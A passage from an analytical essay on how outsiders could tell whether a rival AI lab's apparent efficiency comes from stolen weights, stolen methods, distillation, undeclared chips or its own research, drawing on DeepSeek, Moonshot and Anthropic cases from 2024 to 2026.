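| 3× | 3.1 years | 2.1 years | 1.0 year |
| 10× | 1.5 years | 1.0 year | 0.5 years |
| 16× | 1.2 years | 0.8 years | 0.4 years |

The faster everyone's methods improve, the less time a theft saves. These times are for matching the source lab's current model, and the lab will have a better one by then.

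The assumption of constant compute may be too favorable to the rival. In Gundlach and colleagues' results, only 12% of the efficiency gain (on a logarithmic scale) does not depend on larger runs. If a lab with a fixed number of chips got only that share, its efficiency would grow by about 14% a year instead of 200%, and closing the gap would take 26 years. This is an extreme reading of experiments that used tiny models and left out post-training, but it shows how strongly the time needed to catch up depends on whether methods keep improving without larger runs.

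When the rival does match the source lab's current model with 10^26 FLOP, its apparent efficiency will be 90, equal to the lower bound calculated earlier for a thief with copied weights. Ordinary research would produce that figure in three years, but reaching it next month would be extraordinary. Outsiders therefore have to compare a model with what the best labs could do at the time, and DeepSeek's V3 caused alarm partly because that comparison is hard to make.

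### What DeepSeek reported about V3

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and described it in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, its pretraining compute was

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a thirtieth of the rival's largest run in the worked example. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips. Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours, teaching the model to handle long documents took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the total cost is $5.576 million.

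These numbers are consistent with each other, though many people doubted them. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* calculates that each chip must have sustained about 23% of its theoretical peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic, an unimpressive rate. If anything, Epoch AI was puzzled that the run had cost so much. The likely reason is that a mixture-of-experts model spreads its parameters over many chips, which then have to exchange a lot of data.

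Outsiders can check the model's size because DeepSeek published the weights. The model has 58 layers with 256 specialised blocks each, and every block contains three matrices of 2,048 by 7,168 numbers. Together, these blocks contain about 654 billion parameters, nearly all of the model's total. Outsiders can't check the number of tokens, the chip-hours or the size of the cluster. These figures are consistent with each other, but that only limits how wrong one of them can be if the others are right. If the chips had sustained 40% of their peak speed, the reported hours would have been enough for 1.7 times as many tokens as DeepSeek reported. A larger error in the token count would mean the hours or the number of chips were wrong as well.

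The $5.6 million leaves out DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments. Gregory Allen testified to the US Congress that those experiments numbered in the hundreds. DeepSeek also used one of its own R1-series reasoning models to improve V3's reasoning, and 5,000 chip-hours would not have covered that model's training.

Amodei mentions an unconfirmed report that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion. Running them all for a year would give 438 million chip-hours, and V3's reported total is 0.6% of that.

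### Whether V3 was suspiciously cheap

Amodei argued that V3's low cost was no surprise. If training costs fall about fourfold a year, a lab should be able to match American models trained a year earlier for about a quarter of the cost. He also judged V3 to be worse than those models by about a factor of 2, so it could have cost an eighth as much and still been on trend. He gave the cost of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet only as a few tens of millions of dollars. Eight times V3's reported cost is $45 million, so V3 was cheaper than the trend only if Sonnet cost more than that.

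The factor of 2 is the weakest part of the calculation. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, gives V3 a score of 133 and the June 2024 version of Sonnet 130. V3's score is uncertain by several points, and Amodei says that Sonnet remained much better at real programming work. If the two models were equally good overall, the trend would account for only a fourfold saving. With a $40 million Sonnet, V3's expected cost would then be about 1.8 times its actual cost. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for export controls, so readers may prefer to assume that the models were equally good, which suits his argument less. Even then, the 1.8-fold gap is much smaller than the ordinary differences in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found between models.

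V3 looks more remarkable beside other open models. Meta's Llama 3 70B, released in April 2024, used about twice as much training compute and scores only 123. Eight months of progress at threefold a year would have let DeepSeek match Llama with half the compute, but V3 was far better. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* also says V3 is extremely good for its compute compared with its peers. Epoch AI attributes V3's lead over Llama to design improvements, and possibly to better data.

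Outsiders knew how much compute Meta had used, but not how much OpenAI or Anthropic had. They therefore compared V3 with public models that were less efficient than the best private ones. Epoch AI's own guess was that DeepSeek remained about six months behind the leading American labs in efficiency. If so, its apparent efficiency was below theirs, and there is nothing in V3's compute that only stolen weights could explain. It would fit stolen methods as well as independent research. (Whether DeepSeek trained on other companies' outputs is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

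### Reasoning models, a jump that several labs made

R1, released on 20 January 2025, is harder to reconcile with the idea that independent progress is gradual. DeepSeek made it by adding reinforcement learning to V3, which had come out less than four weeks earlier. R1 scored 139.7 on Epoch AI's index, 6.6 points above V3. The best models without reasoning had been gaining about 6 points a year.

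Epoch AI estimated the compute for the main stage of this training from DeepSeek's papers. The model learned in about 8,000 steps. In each step, it probably answered 1,024 questions 64 times, at an average length of 4,000 tokens:

8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 ≈ 2.1 × 10^12 tokens

Generating a token took about 4 FLOP per active parameter, twice the usual amount because of the way V3 handles long texts, and training on it took another 4. With 37 billion active parameters, the total is about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is less than a fifth of V3's pretraining compute and would cost about $1 million. The figures of 1,024 and 64 come from DeepSeek's earlier work, so the result could easily be wrong by a factor of 2. Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China's Astonishing DeepSeek Model* reports that DeepSeek later published a cost of $294,000 on 512 H800s. If that covers the same work,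 Epoch AI's estimate was more than three times too high.

Training R1, including its base model V3, took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI compares this with 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's o1, but calls that number a "speculative guesstimate". Epoch assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used little compute for the reasoning stage, so the tenfold difference is mainly between V3 and a guess about GPT-4o. GPT-4o came out seven months before V3. Over that time, a threefold yearly growth in efficiency would explain a factor of 2, and tenfold growth a factor of 4. The rest could be an error in the guess or a real difference between the labs.

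Other labs made this jump too. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and the full version, which scores 142.7, on 17 December. The version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking that Epoch AI lists at 136.2 came out the day after R1, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 141.8 in late February. Amodei attributes these jumps to an unusual "crossover point" in reinforcement learning. He says labs had spent so little on it that raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, and anyone with a strong pretrained model could afford that. He expected the opportunity to disappear as spending rose.

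The fast spread does not require theft. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* said other labs' attempts to repeat DeepSeek's recipe suggest it works without examples from OpenAI's models. The shift to reasoning models also sped up the whole field. Since the first of these models, the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. An outsider who projected the earlier trend forward would therefore have suspected almost every leading lab of theft.

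### A sudden gain at Anthropic

Leading labs can also jump ahead on their own. In April 2026, Anthropic reported an unusual gain in its system card (a document describing a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. Using its own version of Epoch AI's index, which includes many internal tests, the company fitted one straight line to its models' earlier scores and another to the later ones, including Mythos Preview's. The later line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on where the company placed the break.

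*Over eight months of progress in two*, an outside analysis, takes its title from the highest and least reliable of these ratios. That ratio puts the break at Claude Opus 4.6, the model just before Mythos Preview, so only two models determine the later line. The analyst read the scores off Anthropic's chart and got a gain of about 8 points in two months, or roughly six months of progress at the old rate. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above its earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, a lead of about five months. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* found the model about seven months ahead of trend on tests of computer hacking.

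Anthropic interviewed the staff involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, with little help from AI. It considers the details sensitive and did not publish them, but it told outside reviewers more. The outside analyst thought a larger training run had probably also contributed. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only one point above the old trend, so the company's other models had not all risen above the trend by a similar amount at the same time.

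Anthropic was already among the leaders and had no clearly better model to copy. From outside, though, its jump looks much like one produced by stolen weights. Scores rose suddenly, nobody can check the explanation, and a less capable model followed. If a lab with few chips had published the same scores in the same order, many people would have suspected theft.

A jump alone therefore shows only that something changed between two releases. The lab may have found a better method, done a larger run, used more inference compute, or held a model back until it was ready. If half of the labs that steal nothing make a jump of this size within two years, seeing one would only double the odds of theft, even if every lab that steals makes one.

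### The record that development leaves

A lab that develops its own models usually produces a series of them. DeepSeek's scores on Epoch AI's index rose over a longer period, with one large increase from V3 to R1.

| DeepSeek model | Release | Score | Highest score by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2 | May 2024 | 124.6 | 127.6 |
| V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | 142.7 |
| R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 142.7 |
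| R1, updated | May 2025 | 142.0 | 147.1 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 153.1 |
| V4-Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | 161.7 |
| V4 Flash, updated | July 2026 | 154.4 | 162.5 |

DeepSeek's scores rose by almost 15 points in the 18 months after R1, or about 10 points a year. The frontier rose faster, so DeepSeek fell further behind, as one would expect of a lab with less compute. If R1 had been a stolen model, DeepSeek's progress should have nearly stopped afterwards.

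Papers document how these models built on earlier work. *The DeepSeek Series*, a technical overview, goes back to DeepSeek's first language models, when its researchers were studying how performance depends on compute and how to keep large training runs stable. V2 introduced a way to save memory by compressing the data a model stores about the text it has processed, and V3 reused it. The V3 report also includes ablations, experiments in which researchers train a model with and without one technique to measure its effect. These cover DeepSeek's method of sharing work among the specialised blocks, training the model to predict several tokens at once, and 8-bit arithmetic.

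Other labs can repeat an ablation, so publishing a fabricated one would be risky. Amodei, who had reason to play down DeepSeek's work, called its innovations "genuine and impressive". But ablations do not rule out stolen methods, because a lab that stole an unfamiliar technique would also want to test it on a small model first, and could publish the results as its own. Dates are more useful, because a lab that publicly described a technique before anyone else is known to have used it is much less likely to have stolen it.

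A thief may find a shortage of failed experiments the hardest part of its record to explain. Epoch AI's essay on software progress cites an OpenAI researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 as saying that many ideas look good in small experiments and then fail in large ones. A lab that found its own methods should have many such failures, more than a thief who already knew which ideas worked. DeepSeek reported that it never had to restart V3's pretraining from an earlier point, so its failures presumably came before that, in the experiments that the $5.6 million figure excludes.

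Labs rarely publish their failures, but an inspector with access to internal logs could look for them and should also be able to see how much compute they used. Even the followers that Denain and Wu studied spent several times as much on other research computing as on final runs, so a lab that trained an unusually efficient model after almost no experiments would have to explain where its methods came from.

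## Distillation, undeclared compute and combined thefts

The published figures for V3 don't show whether DeepSeek also trained on other companies' outputs. A lab that does so benefits from compute that doesn't appear in its own accounts, even though nobody has stolen a file. A lab can also seem unusually efficient because outsiders don't know about some of its chips. A thief who keeps stolen weights private can use them to build models that show few of the usual signs of theft.

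### What distillation saves

In distillation, a model called the student trains on the answers of a stronger model called the teacher. The student has to be fairly capable already, so the rival must pretrain a base model or use an open one. The student picks up behaviour from the teacher, such as skills and habits of phrasing, but none of its weights, so the weight comparisons described earlier would show no link between the two models.

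The extra training takes little compute. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens of text. Training a model with 32 billion parameters on that text takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, a five-thousandth of the compute used to train R1 and its base model. The source lab also uses little compute to generate the text. If the teacher has 100 billion active parameters, generating 100 billion tokens of answers takes about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.02% of the rival's largest run in the worked example. The answers are valuable because the source lab used 10^27 FLOP to train a model that could give them.

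If distillation cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor d, the rival's effective compute becomes

E = d × A × C

With an efficiency of 3, a run of 10^26 FLOP and a d of 3, the rival reaches 9 × 10^26 and its apparent efficiency is 9, the same result as a complete theft of the source lab's methods. A d of 6 would give an apparent efficiency of 18, twice the limit for stolen methods alone, so a rival that looks more efficient than the source lab has not necessarily stolen its weights. The rival would need a d of 30 to match the source lab's model.

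A weight thief's apparent efficiency rises without limit as it uses less compute to adapt the stolen model. A distiller's apparent efficiency is limited because its compute total includes training its base model. That limit doesn't apply if someone else trained the base model and outsiders leave that compute out of the total, an error they could have made with Composer 2.

In its April essay on labs with little compute, Epoch AI tentatively estimates d as a several-fold saving. Part of its evidence is DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Distillation cut the pretraining compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and more than a hundredfold on MATH, a set of competition problems. Epoch AI was wary of relying on either result because they differed so much.

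The broader evidence is limited. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. But distillation was only one part of its recipe, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound on the saving from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. These are savings in training text and model size, and neither converts neatly into training compute.

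The Qwen results also show where distillation starts to fail.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

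The smallest student still gets 84% on MATH, but on AIME, a harder mathematics competition, it scores barely a third of what R1 does. Anyone who tested it only on MATH would greatly overestimate how much of the teacher's ability it had absorbed. (The column of active parameters understates the gap in size, because R1 has 671 billion parameters in total and the Qwen models use all of theirs for every token.)

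Epoch AI doubts that distillation can save a factor of ten across a broad range of skills. Besides the losses in small students, it notes that distilled models may do well on the tests their developers had in mind but worse in general, especially at recalling facts. A leading lab can also reserve its best model for itself or selected customers. And a model that reasons well in many settings usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning, which the rival has to build and pay for too. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but doesn't close it. The saving can be much larger for a single narrow skill.

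### What distillation looks like from outside

A model's uneven skills could come from distillation or from other causes. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on coding tests such as SWE-bench Verified than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. Coding may be easier to distil, or Chinese labs may have put their limited resources into it because customers pay for it. CNAS concludes that outsiders can't use the models' scores to tell these explanations apart.

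Inherited habits are also incomplete evidence of distillation. CNAS lists several uses of a teacher, including writing training examples, cleaning data and grading another model's attempts during reinforcement learning. A student trained on the teacher's text is likely to pick up some of its phrasing, but a student that receives only grades may not, so a model without the teacher's habits could still have been distilled from it. A lab whose model does have those habits may not have used the teacher directly, since one lab can distil an American model and other labs can then distil the result.

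Timing may be more useful, because a lab can't distil a model before gaining access to it. Gains from distillation should therefore follow the source lab's releases, and should fade if the rival loses access while the source lab keeps improving. A rival that stole methods would keep its higher efficiency whether or not it kept access.

Zhipu's newest open model shows how hard this is to apply. The Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and of the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party cite an American developer's finding that the model could build complete software exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from general release only five months earlier, so ordinary customers could not have distilled it. That is evidence against distillation, but Zhipu could have learned from other strong American models that had gone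 on sale in the meantime.

### The accusations of 2026

Companies that sell access to models have much better evidence than test scores, because they can see the requests. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had identified each lab with high confidence, partly from network addresses and the data attached to requests, and that other companies had corroborated some of the attributions. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours. None of the three labs had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

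Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS points out that if the three labs had split this total equally, each would still have had far more than the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. But the split was uneven. If all the exchanges were of similar length, DeepSeek collected between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's examples, while MiniMax collected at least 120 billion. The total therefore reflects MiniMax's collection much more than that of DeepSeek, the lab whose efficiency caused the alarm.

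In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that distillation let foreign companies release models that appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In July, he accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, to build Kimi K3 (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026).

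Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes several researchers who called the accusation political and said that nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs, which has no bearing on how much K3 gained. The article also quotes a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, who replied that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, so the accusation implied that Moonshot had trained a frontier model in 15 days. This timing is good evidence against the claim that Moonshot built the whole of K3 from Fable's answers, but weaker evidence against the claim that it used them in post-training. Training a model with 104 billion active parameters on 100 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could do in two days. Moonshot would still have had to collect the answers and test the result in the remaining time, unless it had access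 to Fable before 1 July.

The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI repeats the claim about Fable. The agencies also describe distillation as the core of six Chinese companies' development strategies, "not merely a supplement". They call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data.

The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but some of those models came out too late to have contributed to the original releases that seemed so cheap. V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Of the listed models, Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September, after the period the agencies give. These three models could have contributed only to later versions of V3 and R1. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, also on the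 list, were available early enough for the original releases.

Adding the price of the data might not change the $5.6 million by much. At an assumed $15 per million tokens, the exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek would have cost $20,000 to $60,000. That estimate excludes other companies' models and any exchanges Anthropic failed to detect. The more important omission is the amount DeepSeek would have spent to produce equally good data without a teacher model. Neither DeepSeek nor the agencies have published that figure.

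Anthropic published much larger numbers a few days after the advisory. *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the company described nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns and attributed 151 million of them, between May and July, to Alibaba. If Lambert's token counts also apply here, Alibaba's exchanges contained 1.4 to 3.8 trillion tokens. That would be roughly a tenth to a quarter of the text that Moonshot used to pretrain Kimi K2, enough to affect much more than the last stage of training. But the exchanges may have been shorter, and not every exchange is a usable training example. Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that only one of the distillation cases it describes involved its Fable or Mythos-class models.

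Anthropic also alleged that Chinese labs had forwarded their customers' questions to Claude and presented the replies as their own models' work, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026). If a lab did this during a test, the score would measure Claude's performance, and dividing it by the lab's training compute would be meaningless. When the lab publishes its model's weights, outsiders can check for this by running the model themselves and comparing it with the online service.

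### How much Chinese progress depends on it

The strongest official claim about the overall effect came in November from the House chairmen Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, whose third finding is that "much of the PRC’s apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models". Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that they drew on hearings, classified briefings and agency advisories. Some of their evidence is in a classified annex, so outsiders cannot check it all. Just Security argues more moderately that China's apparent efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone.

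Helen Toner, who leads a Georgetown University research centre and formerly sat on OpenAI's board, however, told the Senate in April that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese labs could follow so closely (Toner 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). She accepted that there was strong evidence of distillation by Chinese companies, but said that several other factors, legitimate and illegitimate, were "at least as important". She pointed to real innovation by Chinese researchers and to the possible theft of other secrets through hacking and insiders. She added that a distiller can speed up or skip some stages of development but can't steal a whole model.

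The chairmen and Toner disagree less than it seems. Suppose that over a year a lab triples its training compute, triples the efficiency of its methods and gains another factor of 3 from distillation. Its effective compute rises 27-fold, and distillation accounts for a third of that on a logarithmic scale. It would then be fair to say both that much of the progress depended on American models, as the chairmen do, and that other factors mattered at least as much, as Toner does. The agencies' word "core" is harder to defend, unless they have evidence of a much larger saving than Epoch AI found.

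Toner spoke before most of the exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, and the chairmen had access to secret material, so the later finding may rest on better information. But counts of accounts and exchanges show how hard a lab tried to distil, not how much it gained. CNAS says that training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, would measure the gain. Outsiders have neither the base model nor the data, and at frontier scale the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS thinks that distillation matters a great deal, partly because competent companies would not put so much effort into something that didn't work. That is a reasonable argument that the gain is worth more than distillation costs, but because distillation costs little, the gain could still be small.

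Chinese officials rejected the advisory without addressing its details. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called the accusations unfounded and attributed China's progress to self-reliance (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Anthropic and the American agencies also call distillation legitimate, but they object to unauthorised access and to using the answers to build a competitor. Neither ministry's reply helps to estimate d.

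### Chips that outsiders don't count

Smuggled and rented chips can produce an anomaly with no inherited behaviour at all. Let k be the compute a lab really used, divided by the compute that outsiders think it used. Its apparent efficiency is then

E / (C / k) = k × A

If outsiders underestimate a rival's training compute, they overestimate its efficiency by the same factor. If the rival in the worked example trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and outsiders estimated 10^26, its real efficiency of 3 would look like 9. To reach an apparent efficiency of 90, the minimum for the weight thief using all its known chips, the rival would have to hide 29 of every 30 chips it used. It would need 960,000 H100s for 90 days while outsiders believed it had 32,000.

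Undeclared chips could also cause smaller errors. Lohn's testimony mentioned billions of dollars' worth of smuggled chips. By the figures Amodei cited, $1 billion would buy 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, or fewer at black-market prices. If a single lab with 32,000 known H100s obtained all 50,000, its actual compute would be about 2.6 times the known amount (k ≈ 2.6), and an efficiency of 3 would look like 7.7.

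Outsiders can also count the chips correctly but get the type wrong. According to TechNews' *Kimi K3 遭白宮官員點名，蒸餾 Fable 並違規使用 GB300 訓練* (2026), a White House official claimed that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia GB300s in Thailand. If the claim is true, an analyst who assumed the same number of H100s would underestimate Moonshot's compute by a factor of two to three.

A lab with hidden chips is training its models in the ordinary way, so its models should improve on most tasks and keep improving. If the hidden share of its compute stays constant, every model looks k times as efficient as it is. Apparent efficiency jumps only when that share grows, for instance when the lab starts renting a large foreign data centre. Better methods could produce the same jump, so distinguishing the two causes would require information about the lab's chips.

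Errors of this size multiply the apparent savings from distillation. A rival that had stolen no weights or methods could have an efficiency of 3, a threefold saving from distillation and 2.6 times as much compute as outsiders believe. Its apparent efficiency would then be about 23, two and a half times the source lab's.

### Stolen weights behind a different model

A thief who keeps the copied model private can still release other models, trained from scratch with the copy's help. The table applies the worked example to several ways of using the copy. The rival's own efficiency starts at 3, and all the figures except the first assume a new training run of 10^26 FLOP.

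| How the rival uses the copied weights | Calculation | Apparent efficiency | What the released model resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapts and releases them | 9 × 10^27 / 10^25 | 900 | Stolen weights |
| Uses them as a private teacher, saving a factor of 3 | 3 × 3 | 9 | Distillation |
| Uses them to speed up research by half for a year | 3 × 3^1.5 | 15.6 | Independent progress |
| Learns two techniques worth 1.2 each from them | 3 × 1.2^2 | 4.3 | Stolen methods |

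When the thief uses the stolen model as a teacher, the student starts from its own random weights, so comparing its weights with the stolen model's should show no match. The jump shrinks from a factor of at least 30 to the several-fold gain of ordinary distillation. The gain may be somewhat larger, because the thief can generate as much text as its chips allow. A model with 104 billion active parameters would use about 2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate 10 trillion tokens, or 2% of the compute in the rival's training run. The saving of 3 in the table may therefore be too low for a private teacher, though Epoch AI's doubts about small students and general ability would still apply.

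A rival that distilled from a private copy of a model would send no requests to the source lab, so the lab would have no record of it. If a rival's model behaved strikingly like Claude and Anthropic found no matching traffic, a private copy would be one explanation. The rival might also have distilled a third lab's model that had itself learned from Claude, bought access through another company, or trained on Claude's answers from the public web.

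It would be stronger evidence if a rival's model repeated rare mistakes peculiar to a source-lab model that had not yet gone on sale. Ordinary customers could not have supplied the training text, so someone must have had earlier access, through a theft, a test programme or a member of staff. The source lab could make this comparison privately, but as with any shared mistake, it would need to know how often unrelated models make the same ones.

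A private teacher also goes out of date. MiniMax could switch to a new version of Claude within a day, while a thief has only the version it stole. The thief's later student models might still resemble that version long after competitors' models had begun to resemble newer ones. A second theft or a switch to ordinary distillation would hide the difference.

Using the copy for research leaves even less to see. The stolen model writes code and proposes experiments, and the rival's staff turn the results into better methods. Nothing in the models they eventually release has to come from the copy's weights or answers. If methods improve threefold a year and research runs r times as fast, efficiency grows by

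3^r

in a year. A 50% increase in speed gives 5.2-fold growth, and a doubling gives ninefold. At constant compute, the rival would close its thirtyfold gap in 2.1 years or 1.5 years, instead of 3.1. Its scores would rise steadily, with no sudden step and no plateau.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* found a median growth rate of 16-fold a year for ordinary followers. Both rates here are lower, so an outsider would have no reason to suspect anything. The formula also overstates the thief's gain, because experiments don't run faster when ideas arrive faster. Epoch AI wrote in April that the speed-up leading companies got from their own models was perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

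Even if a lab's research had measurably sped up, that wouldn't be evidence of theft, since labs can legally get similar help from their own models or from open ones. According to CNAS, MiniMax says its M2.7 model helped with its own training. The September advisory also accuses MiniMax of using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its internal software work. An investigator might notice that a lab's research had sped up before it had any known model good enough to help, but would need internal records to do so.

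Copied weights can also reveal some of the source lab's methods. The file shows the number and size of the network's layers and how they fit together. Toner counts this design among a company's algorithmic secrets. The file doesn't contain the training data or a record of failed experiments, so a thief would learn less from it than from a thorough theft of methods. In the table, the thief learns two of the six modest techniques that make up the source lab's lead.

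The rival then has to train a new model. The gain arrives months later and stays well below the source lab's efficiency of 9. If the rival publishes the model, an unusual design might reveal its origin, but only to someone who knows the source lab's unpublished design. Everyone else would see a lab whose new model was 1.44 times as efficient as its previous one, which is about three months of ordinary progress at Amodei's rate of fourfold a year, or about four months at threefold.

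## Which explanation fits which pattern

Outsiders usually see only part of what a lab does, so they need to know which observations can distinguish the explanations. The table compares what each explanation predicts, using the worked example's efficiencies of 9 for the source lab and 3 for the rival.

| Explanation | Training compute | Experiment compute | Inference demand | Timing | Shape of the gain | Apparent efficiency | Inherited traits |
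|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | None, or a small amount for adaptation | Almost none | Starts near zero, grows with use | Weeks after the theft | One large step, then a plateau | 90 or more, with no upper limit | Matching weights, shared rare errors |
| Stolen methods | A full run | Reduced | Ordinary | Months, after a new training run | Up to threefold, lasting into later models | Up to 9 | None in the weights, perhaps an unusual design |
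| Independent progress | A full run | Several times the final run | Ordinary | Mostly gradual, faster when a data centre opens | Steady, with occasional jumps | 3, rising about threefold a year | None |
| Distillation | A full run plus a little extra | Somewhat reduced | Ordinary, while the source lab's chips generate the answers | After the source lab's releases | Several-fold, larger in narrow skills | 9 with a threefold saving, 18 with a sixfold one | Habits and errors, but no matching weights |
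| Undeclared compute | More than outsiders count | More than outsiders count | Ordinary | When the hidden chips start work | Broad and lasting | 3 times the undercount | None |

Stolen weights differ from the other explanations in several columns. Stolen methods, independent progress and undeclared compute are much harder to tell apart, because they differ mainly in experiment compute and the true number of chips, and outsiders can rarely check either.

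### Jumps and chip purchases

A large jump with no sign of a new training cluster fits stolen weights best, because a thief can skip the training run. But the lab may only have improved a model it already had, as DeepSeek did when it turned V3 into R1 with less than a fifth of V3's pretraining compute. It may also have rented its chips. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on 20,000 Nvidia chips in Alibaba's cloud, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Next Web. Anyone who tracked only what Moonshot bought would have seen a much better model and no cluster. Before suspecting theft, an observer should check rented capacity, at home and abroad, and ask whether the jump is too big for a post-training method. (The move to reasoning models was worth roughly a factor of ten.)

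If the lab then buys chips suited to inference, that adds very little evidence of theft. A thief needs them to run the stolen model, but so does any lab with a popular new model. After K3's launch, Moonshot ran out of capacity and put new subscribers on a waiting list, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. Moonshot reportedly serves its models on Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market that has plenty of memory but is much slower at arithmetic than an H100.

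Serving legitimate demand can also require very large hardware purchases. *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* (Ji and Pedone, 2026) quotes an analyst who says that K3 runs well only on racks of GB200s or GB300s, at $4 million to $6 million each. In the vLLM benchmark described earlier, sixteen GB200s handled up to 56 requests at a time. At that rate, serving 10,000 simultaneous requests would take about 2,900 chips, or 40 racks of 72, which would cost $160 million to $240 million.

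The type of chip is also a poor guide to how a lab uses it. Generating attempts for reinforcement learning is inference, so a lab could buy H20s to generate these attempts without using them to serve customers.

Chip purchases made before the jump in capability are more informative than those made after it. A lab that trained its own model must have had the chips months before the release, while a lab that stole the weights could start buying afterwards. The evidence for theft would therefore be an absence of earlier purchases, and its strength depends on how complete the purchase records are.

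A lab doing ordinary research would show steady purchases and rising efficiency. Stolen methods could produce the same pattern, since they raise efficiency once, by a factor of 3 in the example, and a lab could make that gain by itself in a year. Distillation could also produce it, if the lab kept its access to the source lab's models. An observer has no reason to prefer either explanation to ordinary research unless efficiency rises unusually fast or the rise closely follows another lab's releases.

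A jump followed by a plateau fits stolen weights better than any of the patterns above, but it takes time to observe. In the example, the rival can't train anything better than the stolen model for about a year and a half, so if it releases a flagship every six months, the observer has to wait for two or three disappointing models. A lab that stole no weights can also stall after a jump. It may fill a new data centre and have to wait for the next one, or use up a one-time gain such as the early returns to reinforcement learning. A distiller may lose access to its teacher. If a lab keeps improving after a jump, as DeepSeek did after R1, that is useful evidence against stolen weights.

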